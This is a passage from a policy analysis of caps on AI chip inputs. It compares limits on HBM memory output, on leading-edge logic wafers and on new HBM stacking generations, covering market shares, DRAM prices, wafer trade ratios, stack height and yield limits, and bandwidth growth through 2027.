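| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | about 87% | 59% | $8.3 billion | 19% | 15% |
| Leading-edge logic (3–5 nm) | about 10% | 7% | $7.0 billion | 14% | 13% |
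| Other parts | – | – | $5.3 billion | 15% | 10% |

In a separate calculation, Epoch AI estimates that the four designers accounted for over 90% of both HBM and packaging, and about 12% of logic. The calculation uses a 16-week lag for logic, so it compares the same chips with an earlier 12-month period, when wafer production was lower. This report uses the figure of about 11% from the explorer's announcement, though the choice makes little difference to the argument.

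Other estimates support the HBM figure. TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM spending in 2025 at 68%, one point below Epoch's result. Epoch's quarterly figures show the four designers' share of HBM reaching 97% at the end of 2025, but Epoch warns that these figures depend heavily on assumptions about timing and that the annual totals are more reliable. Some of the remaining tenth of the HBM also went into AI chips, because Epoch does not track the chips that Meta, Microsoft and Huawei design.

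The rise in HBM's share of component cost is probably real too. When Epoch AI moved the cost of HBM to the ends of its range and held everything else steady, the share was 48–56% in early 2024 and 60–67% in late 2025. The two ranges overlap only if all the other components are also at the opposite extreme. The share rose mainly because each chip now has more memory, with the B300 having more than twice as much as the H200. These costs cover the chip and its board parts, but not networking, cooling or buildings.

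A cap limits quantity whatever the price, so HBM's large share of the cost does not by itself make it the better component to cap. But the cost shares help show how far AI companies could bid up wafer prices. If logic wafers doubled in price, the components of an AI chip would cost only about 13% more.

### If AI companies can outbid everyone

Suppose a government capped all leading-edge wafers, and AI companies could outbid every other buyer for the wafers that remained. AI would lose nothing until the cap fell below the amount it already used:

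AI supply left = the lesser of 100% and (capped output ÷ AI's share), with both measured as percentages of present output

At AI's 2025 share of 11%, a cap that halved wafer output would leave AI's supply unchanged and cut everyone else's by 56%. If output fell to 11% of its present level, AI would still have its full supply and other buyers would have no wafers. AI's supply would halve only when output fell to 5.5% of its present level. By then AI would have lost about 210,000 wafers a year and other buyers 3.4 million, or 16 for every wafer that AI lost.

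Halving HBM output, by contrast, would reduce the four designers' supply by at least 44%. Even if they outbid all other HBM buyers, they would have only 50 of the 90 units they used before. Under the same assumption, a 55% cut in output would halve their supply.

The outbidding example gives an upper bound on the harm from a broad logic cap. If TSMC instead cut every customer's wafers by the same proportion, halving output would halve AI's supply, and other buyers would lose about 8 wafers for each one AI lost. The actual number is probably between 8 and 16. Epoch AI thinks AI designers could get a larger share of wafers by outbidding others, so it calls logic a "softer constraint" than HBM in 2024 and 2025. Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), analysts at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, report in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that TSMC was giving AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics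 in 2026.

However, TSMC does not simply sell to the highest bidder. According to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026), it could not fill all its orders, but planned to raise its 3 nm prices by only up to 15% in the second half of the year. That would add about 2% to the component cost of an AI chip, far too little to bring demand down to supply. TSMC therefore has to decide who gets wafers, and large customers have some protection. SemiAnalysis reports that Apple's purchase obligations to its suppliers have grown from $8.7 billion to $71 billion.

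### AI's share of logic in 2026

The 11% figure is out of date. In 2025, most AI chips used 5 nm-class processes, while 3 nm lines mainly made chips for phones and PCs. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone used more 3 nm wafers that year than all four AI designers together. In 2026, Nvidia's Rubin, Amazon's Trainium3 and most of Google's new chips moved to 3 nm. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI would take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

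These figures are not directly comparable with Epoch's because they cover only one process and include the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. A rough estimate of AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm and 5 nm wafers combined is 38%, or 1.6 million out of 4.2 million a year. TSMC's 3 nm lines were running at 160,000–175,000 wafers a month in the second quarter, or about 2 million a year, of which AI would use about 1.2 million. The estimate assumes that TSMC made as many 5 nm wafers as in 2025, about 2.2 million, and that AI chips used 0.4 million of them. Including the newer 2 nm process might lower AI's share, since phone makers were moving to it.

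| What the cap covers | AI's share | Cut that halves AI's supply, if AI outbids everyone | Others' loss per wafer (or unit of HBM) AI loses, if AI outbids everyone | The same, if all buyers lose equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–5 nm wafers, 2025 | 11% | 94.5% | 16 | 8 |
| 3–5 nm wafers, 2026 (rough) | 38% | 81% | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2026 | 60% | 70% | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| TSMC's 3 nm wafers, 2027 (forecast) | 86% | 57% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
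| HBM, 2025 | 90% | 55% | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The case against a broad logic cap was much stronger in 2025 than it is now. By 2027, a cap on 3 nm wafers would affect AI almost as directly as a cap on HBM. But chip designers could easily avoid it by moving to 2 nm, as AMD already has for the main computing dies of its MI400 series. A cap that included 2 nm would restrict these designers, but also the phone makers that had moved to 2 nm.

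AI companies would also look to the phone industry for more logic wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected phones to use 437,000 of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026, and calculated that a quarter of these could make about 700,000 more Rubin accelerators. But at 288 GB each, those accelerators would need about 200 million GB of HBM, so a cap on HBM could stop AI companies from using wafers they had outbid phone makers for.

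HBM and logic are both scarce now, and an HBM cap would have no effect if a shortage of another component already kept accelerator output below the level the cap allowed. Packaging was the tightest component in late 2024 and early 2025, when the four designers used 98–99% of TSMC's packaging capacity, and HBM became the tightest later in 2025. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described 3 nm wafers as one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. If there were only enough wafers for 90% of the accelerators that the HBM supply could equip, cutting that supply by up to 10% would not reduce accelerator output.

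### A cap on accelerator dies alone

A government could avoid most of this harm by capping only the wafers that go into accelerators. Phone and laptop makers would keep their wafers and could buy some of the wafers freed by the cap. On the figures above, halving AI's use of 3 nm would free about 600,000 wafers a year, which is more than all phone chips made on that process use.

A logic wafer cap would also free memory, because fewer accelerators need less HBM and memory makers would have DRAM wafers to spare. An HBM cap would free DRAM wafers too, and it would also free logic wafers if each accelerator kept its usual number of stacks. Either policy would then release the same mix of DRAM, logic and packaging capacity for each accelerator that companies did not build. The costs to other industries would differ only if designers changed the amount of memory on each chip.

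A memory cap would therefore cost much less than a cap on all advanced wafers, but little or no less than a cap on accelerator dies. The main advantage of capping HBM is that almost all its buyers use it to make AI chips, so a government could cap total output without checking what each stack is for, as it would have to do with logic wafers.

The advantage also comes from HBM being a specialised product, and would disappear if a government capped DRAM wafers in general. HBM will use about 22% of the three main makers' DRAM wafers by the end of 2026. If HBM buyers could outbid everyone else, a general cap would have to cut DRAM wafer output by 89% to halve the supply of HBM, and phones, PCs and ordinary servers would lose their entire DRAM supply before HBM supply fell at all.

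### What memory plants would make instead

A bit of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer area as a bit of DDR5, by most estimates. This multiple is called the trade ratio. Micron gave a figure of 3 to 1 for HBM3E in June 2024, according to Silicon Almanac's *HBM in two pages*. A Micron engineer repeated it at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026 and said the ratio was growing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron warns HBM wafer penalty is widening with every generation*. TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 4, and Chiam and colleagues expect nearly 4 for HBM4.

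Part of the reason is the layout of the die. An HBM4 die has 256 banks, the blocks of memory cells that can work in parallel, compared with 32 on a DDR5 die. The extra banks need more wiring and power connections, which add to the space taken by the vias and the losses in stacking.

It is possible to check the ratio against production estimates. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) estimates HBM's share of both DRAM wafers and DRAM bits, which together imply a trade ratio against all other DRAM:

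trade ratio = (HBM wafers ÷ HBM bits) ÷ (other DRAM wafers ÷ other DRAM bits)

For the end of 2026, this is (22 ÷ 9) ÷ (78 ÷ 91), or about 2.9. The last row of the table shows how much the supply of ordinary DRAM would grow if makers moved half of their HBM wafers to it.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM's share of DRAM wafers | 18% | 22% | 30% |
| HBM's share of DRAM bits | 8% | 9% | 13% |
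| Implied trade ratio | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Extra ordinary DRAM if HBM halves | 11% | 14% | 21% |

A milder cap that merely held HBM at 22% of wafers through 2027 would leave 11% more ordinary DRAM than TrendForce's forecast implies.

Chiam and colleagues calculated that halving shipments of consumer devices in 2026, which they called an extreme scenario, would free about 55 billion gigabits of DRAM, or 14% of total demand. Their figures imply HBM demand of about 35 billion gigabits. Halving HBM output and using the wafers for ordinary memory, at three gigabits for each gigabit of HBM, would yield about 52 billion gigabits, nearly as much as halving device shipments.

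Accelerators also need ordinary memory in the servers around them. In Nvidia's newest systems, each Vera processor has 1,536 GB and serves two Rubin accelerators, which makes 768 GB per accelerator. The 288 GB of HBM on a Rubin uses as much wafer area as about 864 GB of DDR5. Each Rubin that a memory or logic cap kept from being built would therefore free roughly 1,600 GB of ordinary memory, enough for more than 130 phones with 12 GB each. This estimate would not hold if designers responded to an HBM cap by building the same number of accelerators with less HBM on each.

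The conversion would take time because makers would have to print different dies, and DDR5 needs its own testing and packaging lines. 蘇 (2026) reports in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* that TrendForce found makers could not match server module output to demand even in late 2026, because of shortages of other components, limited packaging and testing capacity, and inflexible wafer lines.

### What the extra memory would be worth

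Ordinary memory has become so expensive that an extra 14% would matter a great deal. According to Tom's Hardware, contract prices for conventional DRAM rose by 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026, 58–63% in the second and 13–18% in the third. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports that TrendForce expected another 10–15% in the fourth. Together, these rises put prices at roughly four times their level at the end of 2025. Very little of the industry's growth came from selling more memory. In the third quarter, DRAM revenue was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments were only about 4% higher, according to Counterpoint figures in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*.

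Buyers outside AI have complained about the memory shortage. CSIS reports that in June 2026, American trade associations for industries including telecoms, carmaking, medical devices and retail asked the Trump administration to act on it. HP told investors in February that memory made up 35% of the cost of building a PC, up from 15–18% a quarter earlier. The research firm Gartner expected PC shipments to fall by more than 10% in 2026. 钛媒体's *史上最好的一份财报*, an article on the memory makers' third-quarter results, cites Huawei's head of consumer devices as saying that memory had added more than $200 to the hardware cost of a phone. Apple raised the prices of Macs, iPads and iPhones.

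Samsung makes both memory and products that use it. In the third quarter, its chip division earned an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won, while the division that makes phones, televisions and appliances lost 0.8 trillion.

The growth in HBM's share of wafers is too small to fully explain the record prices, though Tom's Hardware attributes them to it. The share was due to grow from 18% to 22% during 2026, which leaves about 5% less ordinary DRAM than if it had stayed the same. TrendForce attributes the third-quarter rise mainly to extra orders from American cloud companies for server memory modules. Much of that demand also comes from AI, since AI agents add to the load on ordinary servers, but a cap on HBM would not remove all of it.

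As a rough calculation, suppose a cap on HBM led makers to sell 14% more ordinary memory. Prices would have to fall by about 12% if buyers took 1% more for each 1% fall in price, or by 23% if they took only 0.5% more. DRAM revenue in the third quarter was $192.6 billion. Bernstein's estimates for Samsung and SK Hynix, scaled up to include Micron, suggest that about $20 billion of this was HBM, which leaves about $173 billion for ordinary memory. Buyers would therefore save between $21 billion and $40 billion a quarter on the memory they already buy, but even the larger fall would leave prices about three times as high as at the end of 2025.

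Most of that money would go to the cloud companies. CSIS cites a projection that data centres would take about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026, so phones, PCs, cars and other products might receive a third of the saving. Memory makers would probably send much of the extra output to servers as well. 蘇 reports that they were already moving capacity to servers and that the supply of PC memory might shrink in 2027.

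The cloud companies could then spend their savings on more AI equipment. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that DRAM and flash storage will rise from 47% of their capital spending in 2026 to 68% in 2027, while total capital spending grows by 50%. This implies their spending on everything else would fall by about 9%. Cheaper memory would lessen that fall. An HBM cap would still limit how many standard accelerators they could buy, but they could spend the money on ordinary servers or on AI chips that use other kinds of memory.

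Long-term contracts would delay any fall in prices. Nearly half of DRAM purchases are under agreements with price ceilings, according to Evertiq. 钛媒体 reports that memory makers have been adding price floors, minimum volumes and advance payments to such agreements, and that SK Hynix has committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. Buyers whose contracts have a price floor might benefit little from lower prices at first.

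### What makers earn from HBM and DDR5

A maker deciding how to use a wafer can compare the two products with a simple formula:

revenue from an HBM wafer ÷ revenue from a DDR5 wafer = HBM's price per bit relative to DDR5 ÷ trade ratio

According to TrendForce, HBM3E cost more than four times as much per bit as DDR5 in the second quarter of 2025. At a trade ratio of 3, an HBM wafer brought in at least a third more revenue than a DDR5 wafer. Many analysts still assumed this advantage held at the start of 2026. In January, Jishnu and Ansari (2026) wrote in *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher* that HBM had much higher margins and that all three makers therefore favoured it.

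By then HBM was already losing its profit advantage over standard memory. HBM prices are set in yearly negotiations, and Nvidia began talks for 2026 in May 2025, when buyers still had more bargaining power. TrendForce (2025) reports that the first 2026 prices for HBM3E were well below those of 2025. DDR5 prices then rose sharply. In the first quarter of 2026, 64 GB DDR5 server modules overtook HBM in both revenue per wafer and profitability, according to TrendForce. *While DDR5 Margins Reportedly Surpass HBM* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that in March the chairman of SK Hynix's parent group put the margin on HBM at about 60% and the margin on standard memory at about 80%, and that Micron's chief executive also said HBM was now less profitable than standard memory.

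Later prices show the same pattern. TMTPost (钛媒体) reports that SK Hynix agreed to sell HBM4 to Nvidia for about $560 a stack in 2026. A 36 GB stack holds 288 gigabits, so the price is about $1.94 per gigabit. In October, the contract price of a 16 GB DDR5 module was $275, or about $2.15 per gigabit. At these prices, a wafer of DDR5 brings in more than three times as much as a wafer of HBM4. These figures conflict with Tom's Hardware's statement in August that HBM sells for about five times as much per bit as DDR5.

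HBM contracts for 2027 should narrow the gap. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) forecasts HBM4 prices of $3 to $5.50 per gigabit, or 1.4 to 2.6 times the October price of DDR5. Even the high end is below the trade ratio, so DDR5 would remain the better use of a wafer unless its price fell.

Makers have responded to these incentives only partly. According to Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix prioritize DDR5 as margins near HBM levels*, the two Korean companies were reportedly sending their flexible capacity to DDR5 and other conventional memory while delivering the HBM they had promised. They have reason to keep making HBM because AI servers need both kinds of memory, and a maker that supplies only the more profitable kind could delay its own customers. But market conditions already discouraged makers from producing extra HBM in 2026,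 so a cap near the volumes in existing contracts would have cost them very little.

### Who would lose

HBM now makes up a small share of the makers' DRAM revenue. At SK Hynix, Bernstein estimates that the share was about 14% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 40% in late 2024. Its estimate for Samsung is about 12%. A cap would have hurt SK Hynix badly two years ago, but in 2026 the company's concentration on HBM was at times a handicap. TrendForce found that falling HBM contract prices held back SK Hynix's average price in the first quarter, and Han (2026) reports in *DRAM price surge lifts Samsung and Micron as SK Hynix loses share* that the company gained less than its rivals from the surge in ordinary memory prices.

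The makers could still lose from a deep cut. In the example above, ordinary DRAM revenue would stay at $173 billion a quarter if prices fell by 12%, but would drop to about $152 billion if they fell by 23%. Halving HBM sales would remove another $10 billion at current prices. AI companies would presumably bid up the price of the remaining HBM, and if it doubled, the makers would recover that $10 billion. A cap would restrict the makers' output much as a cartel does, and because there are three suppliers and few substitutes, much of the resulting profit would go to them.

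A cap that took effect in 2027 would force Samsung and SK Hynix to break contracts, because they have already sold their HBM for that year. Many customers have also paid in advance for memory. Micron held $12.9 billion of long-term customer payments in September 2026, up from $142 million a year earlier, although these cover more than HBM.

AI chip designers, the cloud companies that buy from them, and anyone who pays for AI services would lose the most. TSMC would lose packaging work, for which the four designers paid about $8 billion in 2025. It could resell many of the unused 3 nm wafers to phone makers, though perhaps at lower prices.

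Some chip designers would lose more than others. Nvidia took 69% of HBM by value in 2025, compared with about 8% for Google, 7% for AMD and 6% for Amazon. If Nvidia could outbid its rivals, a cap that halved HBM output could leave it with most of the remaining supply and push the smaller designers out, unless a government also decided how to divide the quota among them.

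## Product roadmaps and standards: what a freeze on stacking would hold back

Under a generation freeze, memory makers could sell as many HBM stacks as they liked, but the stacks would stop improving. The effect on AI would depend on which kind of improvement the freeze covered, because a taller stack holds more data without delivering it any faster.

### Four ways to improve a stack

Two formulas describe a stack:

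- capacity = DRAM layers × capacity of each die
- bandwidth = data lines × speed of each line

HBM makers can add layers, make each die denser, widen the connection or speed up its lines. The number of layers is not part of the bandwidth formula. btarunr's *JEDEC Updates Groundbreaking High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard* reproduces an early version of the standard, which allowed stacks of two, four or eight dies, all at the same full bandwidth.

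The table compares one stack in Nvidia's H100 with one in its Rubin accelerator. Nvidia lists 288 GB of memory and 19.2 TB/s of bandwidth for Rubin, which has eight stacks.

| | H100 stack (2022) | Rubin stack (2026) | Growth | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM layers | 8 | 12 | 1.5-fold | capacity |
| Capacity of each die | 2 GB | 3 GB | 1.5-fold | capacity |
| Data lines | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2-fold | bandwidth |
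| Speed of each line | 5.2 Gb/s | 9.4 Gb/s | 1.8-fold | bandwidth |
| **Capacity of the stack** | 16 GB | 36 GB | 2.25-fold | |
| **Bandwidth of the stack** | 0.67 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s | 3.6-fold | |

If a government had banned stacks of more than eight layers in 2022, Rubin's stacks would hold 24 GB instead of 36 GB, but their bandwidth could still be 2.4 TB/s. A shorter stack is also easier to cool, which might make it easier to run its data lines faster.

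Denser dies can also make up for missing layers. JEDEC's HBM4 standard allows up to 16 layers, with dies of 24 or 32 gigabits (3 or 4 GB), so a stack can hold 48 GB with sixteen of the smaller dies or twelve of the larger ones. SK Hynix has developed 48 GB stacks of both heights, a 16-high HBM4 and a 12-high HBM4E (Mujtaba, 2026, *SK Hynix Previews HBM4E Memory at Computex*, describes the HBM4E). With 32-gigabit dies, a 12-layer limit would block only the increase from 48 GB to 64 GB.

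Changing the speed of each data line can change bandwidth a lot within one generation of memory. Nvidia first planned to run Rubin's memory at 6.4 Gb/s per line, below the 8 Gb/s in JEDEC's standard. It later asked for 10.8 Gb/s, and SemiAnalysis reported that the memory makers were having trouble reaching that speed. The speed Nvidia now lists works out to about 9.4 Gb/s. Even so, Rubin has 48% more bandwidth than Nvidia first announced, with the same generation of memory and the same number of data lines.

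Makers could easily get around a limit on the width of the connection by running each line faster. JEDEC's SPHBM4, a narrower variant of HBM4, has only 512 external lines, but Shilov (2026), in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, reports that it is meant to deliver HBM4-class bandwidth. Each line would have to run at 32 Gb/s to reach 2 TB/s. A freeze meant to hold back bandwidth would therefore have to limit the bandwidth of the whole stack.

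### Why taller stacks are harder to make

A memory stack can be no taller than the logic die beside it. When a packaging plant attaches an accelerator's cold plate, it grinds the logic die and the memory stacks back to bare silicon, and a taller stack would stick up above the logic die. Jaesik Lee, who heads package engineering at SK Hynix's American subsidiary, gave this explanation at a chip conference in August 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026*. Logic wafers are 775 micrometres (µm) thick, and an HBM4 stack has the same limit.

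Every extra layer therefore leaves less room for the others. The next table divides the height limit by the number of dies, including the base die. The last two rows use limits that the industry is discussing.

| Stack | Height limit | Average room per die |
|---|---|---|
| 8-high HBM3E | 720 µm | 80 µm |
| 12-high HBM3E | 720 µm | 55 µm |
| 12-high HBM4 | 775 µm | 60 µm |
| 16-high HBM4 | 775 µm | 46 µm |
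| 20-high, same limit | 775 µm | 37 µm |
| 20-high, higher limit | 900 µm | 43 µm |
| 20-high, highest limit under discussion | 1,000 µm | 48 µm |

These averages include the joints between dies. Most dies are thinner than the average because the top one must be much thicker to survive handling, as Patel and colleagues explain. Tom's Hardware reports that the dies in SK Hynix's 16-high HBM4 are around 50 µm thick, but sixteen such dies would be 800 µm tall without any joints, so the true figure must be lower. Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding* gives a range of 30 to 50 µm for current dies.

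Thin dies warp, and the gaps between them become harder to fill. In SK Hynix's 16-high HBM4, the gaps are half as wide as in the 12-high version. Jaesik Lee said the main manufacturing challenge of the taller stack was filling these gaps while keeping the dies flat.

Heat is the next difficulty, because a thinner die contains proportionally more oxide, which conducts heat poorly, and faster lines release more heat in the same area. According to SK Hynix, the thermal burden has grown 2.2-fold over the generations it compared. DRAM tolerates heat badly, and Patel and colleagues report that HBM faults are already the most common cause of accelerator failures in large data centres. Han (2026) reports in *HBM4 battle shifts to cooling as hybrid bonding slips* that industry sources expect cooling to decide which makers win the next round of high-capacity HBM.

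Power has to travel up through every layer, and the voltage drops on the way. SK Hynix's extra power vias in HBM3E reduced that drop by up to 75% on one of the memory's supply lines. But vias take up space on the die, so a maker that adds them to support more layers gives up some room for memory cells.

Bonding errors also compound, because a stack needs one good bond for each layer of DRAM. The table shows the share of good stacks at three success rates per bond.

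| Success rate per bond | 8 bonds | 12 bonds | 16 bonds | 20 bonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% | 67% |
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 96% | 94% | 92% | 90% |

If each layer bonds successfully 99% of the time, going from 12 to 16 layers reduces the memory a maker gets from the same number of dies by about 4%. This modest loss assumes that bonding stays equally reliable as the dies get thinner. If the success rate were 98% for the taller stack and 99% for the shorter one, the loss would be 18%. For 20-high stacks to work as often as 12-high stacks do at 99%, a maker would have to raise the success rate per layer to 99.4%.

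Actual yields are lower, and companies rarely publish them. Samsung's 12-high HBM4E reached a "reliability yield" of just over 70% in internal tests, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4E yield tops 70%*. If bonding caused all the losses, each bond would succeed about 97% of the time, and a 16-high stack made the same way would yield 62%. Bonding probably causes only some of the losses, so adding layers should lower the yield by less than this.

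### The height limit and hybrid bonding

For years the industry expected hybrid bonding to make room for more layers. Instead of using bumps, makers polish two dies very flat, place them face to face and heat them. According to Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, the copper pads start less than 2.5 nanometres below the surface, then expand until they touch and join. The gap between the dies almost disappears, and heat escapes more easily.

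Hybrid bonding requires extremely clean surfaces, which makes testing difficult. A test probe can scratch a pad or leave particles behind, but a maker that skips the test may build a bad die into a stack and lose all the good dies in it. An engineer at the chipmaker UMC told Semiconductor Engineering that his company polishes the surface again after testing. Patel and colleagues point out that good yields are hard and expensive to get even with two dies. They add that HBM does not need connections as dense as hybrid bonding allows, so the main benefit is the height it saves.

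JEDEC has made that benefit less valuable by allowing taller stacks. The height limit was 720 µm through HBM3E, and 12-high stacks with bumps nearly filled it. A 16-high stack seemed to need hybrid bonding until JEDEC raised the limit to 775 µm for HBM4. TrendForce's *Following JEDEC's HBM4 Standard* (2025) reported in April that the change had made hybrid bonding less urgent. Samsung still said in May that it would use the technique for HBM4, and SK Hynix kept it as a backup, but both companies ended up using bumps.

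The expected date has slipped further since then. In March 2026 companies were discussing a limit of 825–900 µm for 20-high stacks, according to TrendForce's *Industry Weigh 825–900 μm HBM Thickness for 20-High Stacks* (2026). The constraint behind the 775 µm limit is also changing. TSMC's SoIC process, which stacks logic dies, makes the processor several tens of micrometres thicker, so the memory beside it can be taller too. Nvidia and Amazon reportedly plan to use SoIC.

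TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) reports that by July the range of stack heights under discussion for HBM5 had risen to 900–1,000 µm. At that point, forecasters named 16-high HBM4E as the earliest product that might use hybrid bonding. In August, Jaesik Lee said that SK Hynix did not expect the technique to be ready before HBM5.

Makers are still pursuing hybrid bonding. SK Hynix is preparing early to use it in later generations, according to Yu's *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* (2026). SK Hynix executive Lee Kang-wook has called it essential for stacks of 20 layers or more, as TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) reports. The table above suggests that whether such stacks need hybrid bonding depends on the height limit. At 1,000 µm, a 20-high stack would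 have slightly more room per die than SK Hynix's 16-high HBM4, which uses bumps.

A ban on hybrid bonding would therefore affect no HBM now in mass production, and makers could later get around much of it by building taller stacks. A ban on taller stacks alone would push them towards hybrid bonding. To stop makers from adding layers, a freeze would have to cover both hybrid bonding and taller stacks, or limit the number of layers directly. A ban on hybrid bonding might eventually restrain bandwidth too, since industry observers quoted by TrendForce expect makers to need the technique when the number of data connections rises sharply.

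### What makers have ready

SK Hynix's 12-high HBM4 was in mass production by August 2026, and customers were testing its 16-high version. Samsung also plans a 16-high HBM4, but demand for stacks that tall looks weak. In July, TrendForce cited a memory executive who described customers' discussions of 16-high HBM as limited and expected 12-high stacks to remain standard in HBM4E. The 2026 shortage has since given Nvidia a reason to use even shorter stacks.

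Samsung shipped samples of HBM4E in May, and SK Hynix followed in June. Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026) reports that SK Hynix's version has a top speed of 16 Gb/s per line and a power efficiency improvement of more than 20%. At that speed, a stack delivers about 4 TB/s, two thirds more than a Rubin stack with the same number of layers and the same width. Volume production should begin in 2027.

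HBM5 is still in development. Samsung is aiming for twice the performance of HBM4E, according to *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E* in Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware infers that the number of data lines will double to 4,096 and expects about 4 TB/s per stack in 2028 or 2029. That estimate looks low, because SK Hynix's HBM4E samples can already reach 4 TB/s, and doubling the 3.6 TB/s of Samsung's own HBM4E samples would give 7.2 TB/s.

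Samsung and SK Hynix are also testing new cooling structures for HBM5. Samsung claims its version, a block that carries heat away from the stack, lowers thermal resistance by 20%. SK Hynix cannot add its own cooling blocks to generations already in design, so the blocks would not help HBM4 or HBM4E even without a freeze.

Governments would have some warning of each new generation because JEDEC usually settles the main specifications 12 to 18 months before products go on sale. Governments could therefore write a limit before makers had built production lines for the new stacks. But makers may sell products that exceed the standard, as they did with HBM4.

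### How much growth a freeze would remove

Bandwidth per stack rose 3.6-fold between the H100 and Rubin. Over four years, that is about 1.38-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the total bandwidth of the world's AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, so better stacks explain only part of the growth. The rest came from making more accelerators and putting more stacks on each one:

total bandwidth = accelerators × stacks per accelerator × bandwidth per stack

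Growth factors multiply, so each factor's share of the total growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. For bandwidth per stack, that is log 1.38 ÷ log 4.1, or about 23%.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of total growth (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per stack | 1.38-fold | 23% |
| Stacks per accelerator (from 5 to 8) | 1.12-fold | 8% |
| Number of accelerators | 2.65-fold | 69% |
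| **Total** | 4.1-fold | 100% |

If a freeze held bandwidth per stack constant and the other two factors kept growing at these rates, annual shipments of bandwidth would grow about 3.0-fold a year instead of 4.1-fold, and would take 4.2 years to grow a hundredfold instead of 3.3. A freeze alone would therefore slow the growth but could not stop it. After two years, annual shipments would be 53% of what they would have been without the freeze, and after four years 28%.

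The 23% is rough. Using the 22 TB/s (2.75 TB/s per stack) that Nvidia gave at Rubin's launch in January 2026 raises the annual growth to 1.42-fold and the share to 25%. Starting from HBM3's full rated speed of 819 GB/s, which the H100 did not use, lowers the share to 19%. Uncertainty in the total matters less, because Epoch AI's range of 4.0- to 4.5-fold moves the share only between 21% and 23%.

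A larger weakness is that the calculation compares two products from one company, while the total covers chips of several ages from five designers. The table's accelerator count is what remains after dividing out the other factors, so any difference between Nvidia's newest chips and the average chip sold distorts it.

The past rate may also be a poor guide to what a freeze would prevent. If HBM5 arrives in mid-2028 to early 2029 with 4 TB/s per stack, bandwidth per stack would grow about 1.2-fold a year from Rubin's 2.4 TB/s, or 14% of the total trend. At 7.2 TB/s, growth would be about 1.55-fold a year, or 31% of the trend.

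A freeze at the level of Rubin's HBM4 would not take full effect at once, because most HBM sold in the second quarter of 2026 was still HBM3E. HBM3E provides about 1 TB/s per stack in Nvidia's GB300, so average bandwidth per stack could still rise by a factor of 2.4 as HBM4 replaced it. That is nearly three years of growth at the past rate, though the replacement might happen faster. A freeze at HBM3E would take effect sooner, but companies would have to redesign or abandon accelerators that are already in production.

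These estimates measure bandwidth. Usable compute would fall about as much for generating text, where bandwidth is usually the limit, and much less for pretraining.

### Adding more stacks

Accelerator designers could offset a freeze by using more stacks, which can substitute for faster memory. AMD's MI455X has twelve 36 GB stacks of HBM4, for a total of 432 GB and 19.6 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Windows Report's *NVIDIA Reportedly Reduces Rubin HBM4 Bandwidth Target Amid Supply Constraints*. With twelve stacks, each data line needs to run at only about 6.4 Gb/s. Nvidia's Rubin has nearly the same bandwidth from eight stacks, and Wccftech attributes Nvidia's push for faster lines to its smaller number of stacks.

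TSMC expects packages with 20 to 24 stacks by the end of the decade. A package with 24 stacks running at Rubin's present speed would have about 58 TB/s of bandwidth, three times as much as Rubin. Over four years, bandwidth per package would grow 1.32-fold a year, close to the 1.38-fold that the freeze would remove. Packages of this size would also contain more logic silicon, because the stacks have to sit along its edges. Designers could therefore build bigger accelerators, but they might not be able to increase the bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic.

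For the world as a whole, larger packages would not help unless makers also produced more stacks, which they could do partly by keeping stacks short. A maker with 48 million good DRAM dies that bonds each one with 99% success could make about 2.6 million good 16-high stacks or 3.5 million good 12-high ones. If every stack had the same bandwidth, the shorter stacks would supply 39% more total bandwidth. A freeze on layers alone could therefore increase the world's memory bandwidth, provided that base dies and packaging capacity were available for the extra stacks.

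If bandwidth per stack were frozen, makers would need more wafers to supply the same total bandwidth. Matching one 4 TB/s HBM4E stack takes 1.67 of Rubin's HBM4 stacks. The older stacks would use somewhat less wafer area per bit, because HBM's wafer use per bit relative to ordinary DRAM grows with each generation, as Tom's Hardware reported. But the extra stacks would still compete with ordinary memory for wafers. TrendForce expects HBM to take 30% of DRAM wafers by the end of 2027. If a freeze led makers to raise that to 40%, the supply of ordinary DRAM would shrink by about 14%. Phone and PC buyers could then pay more, whereas a cap on HBM volume would free memory for them.

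## The memory shortage of 2026: how chip designers responded to scarce supply

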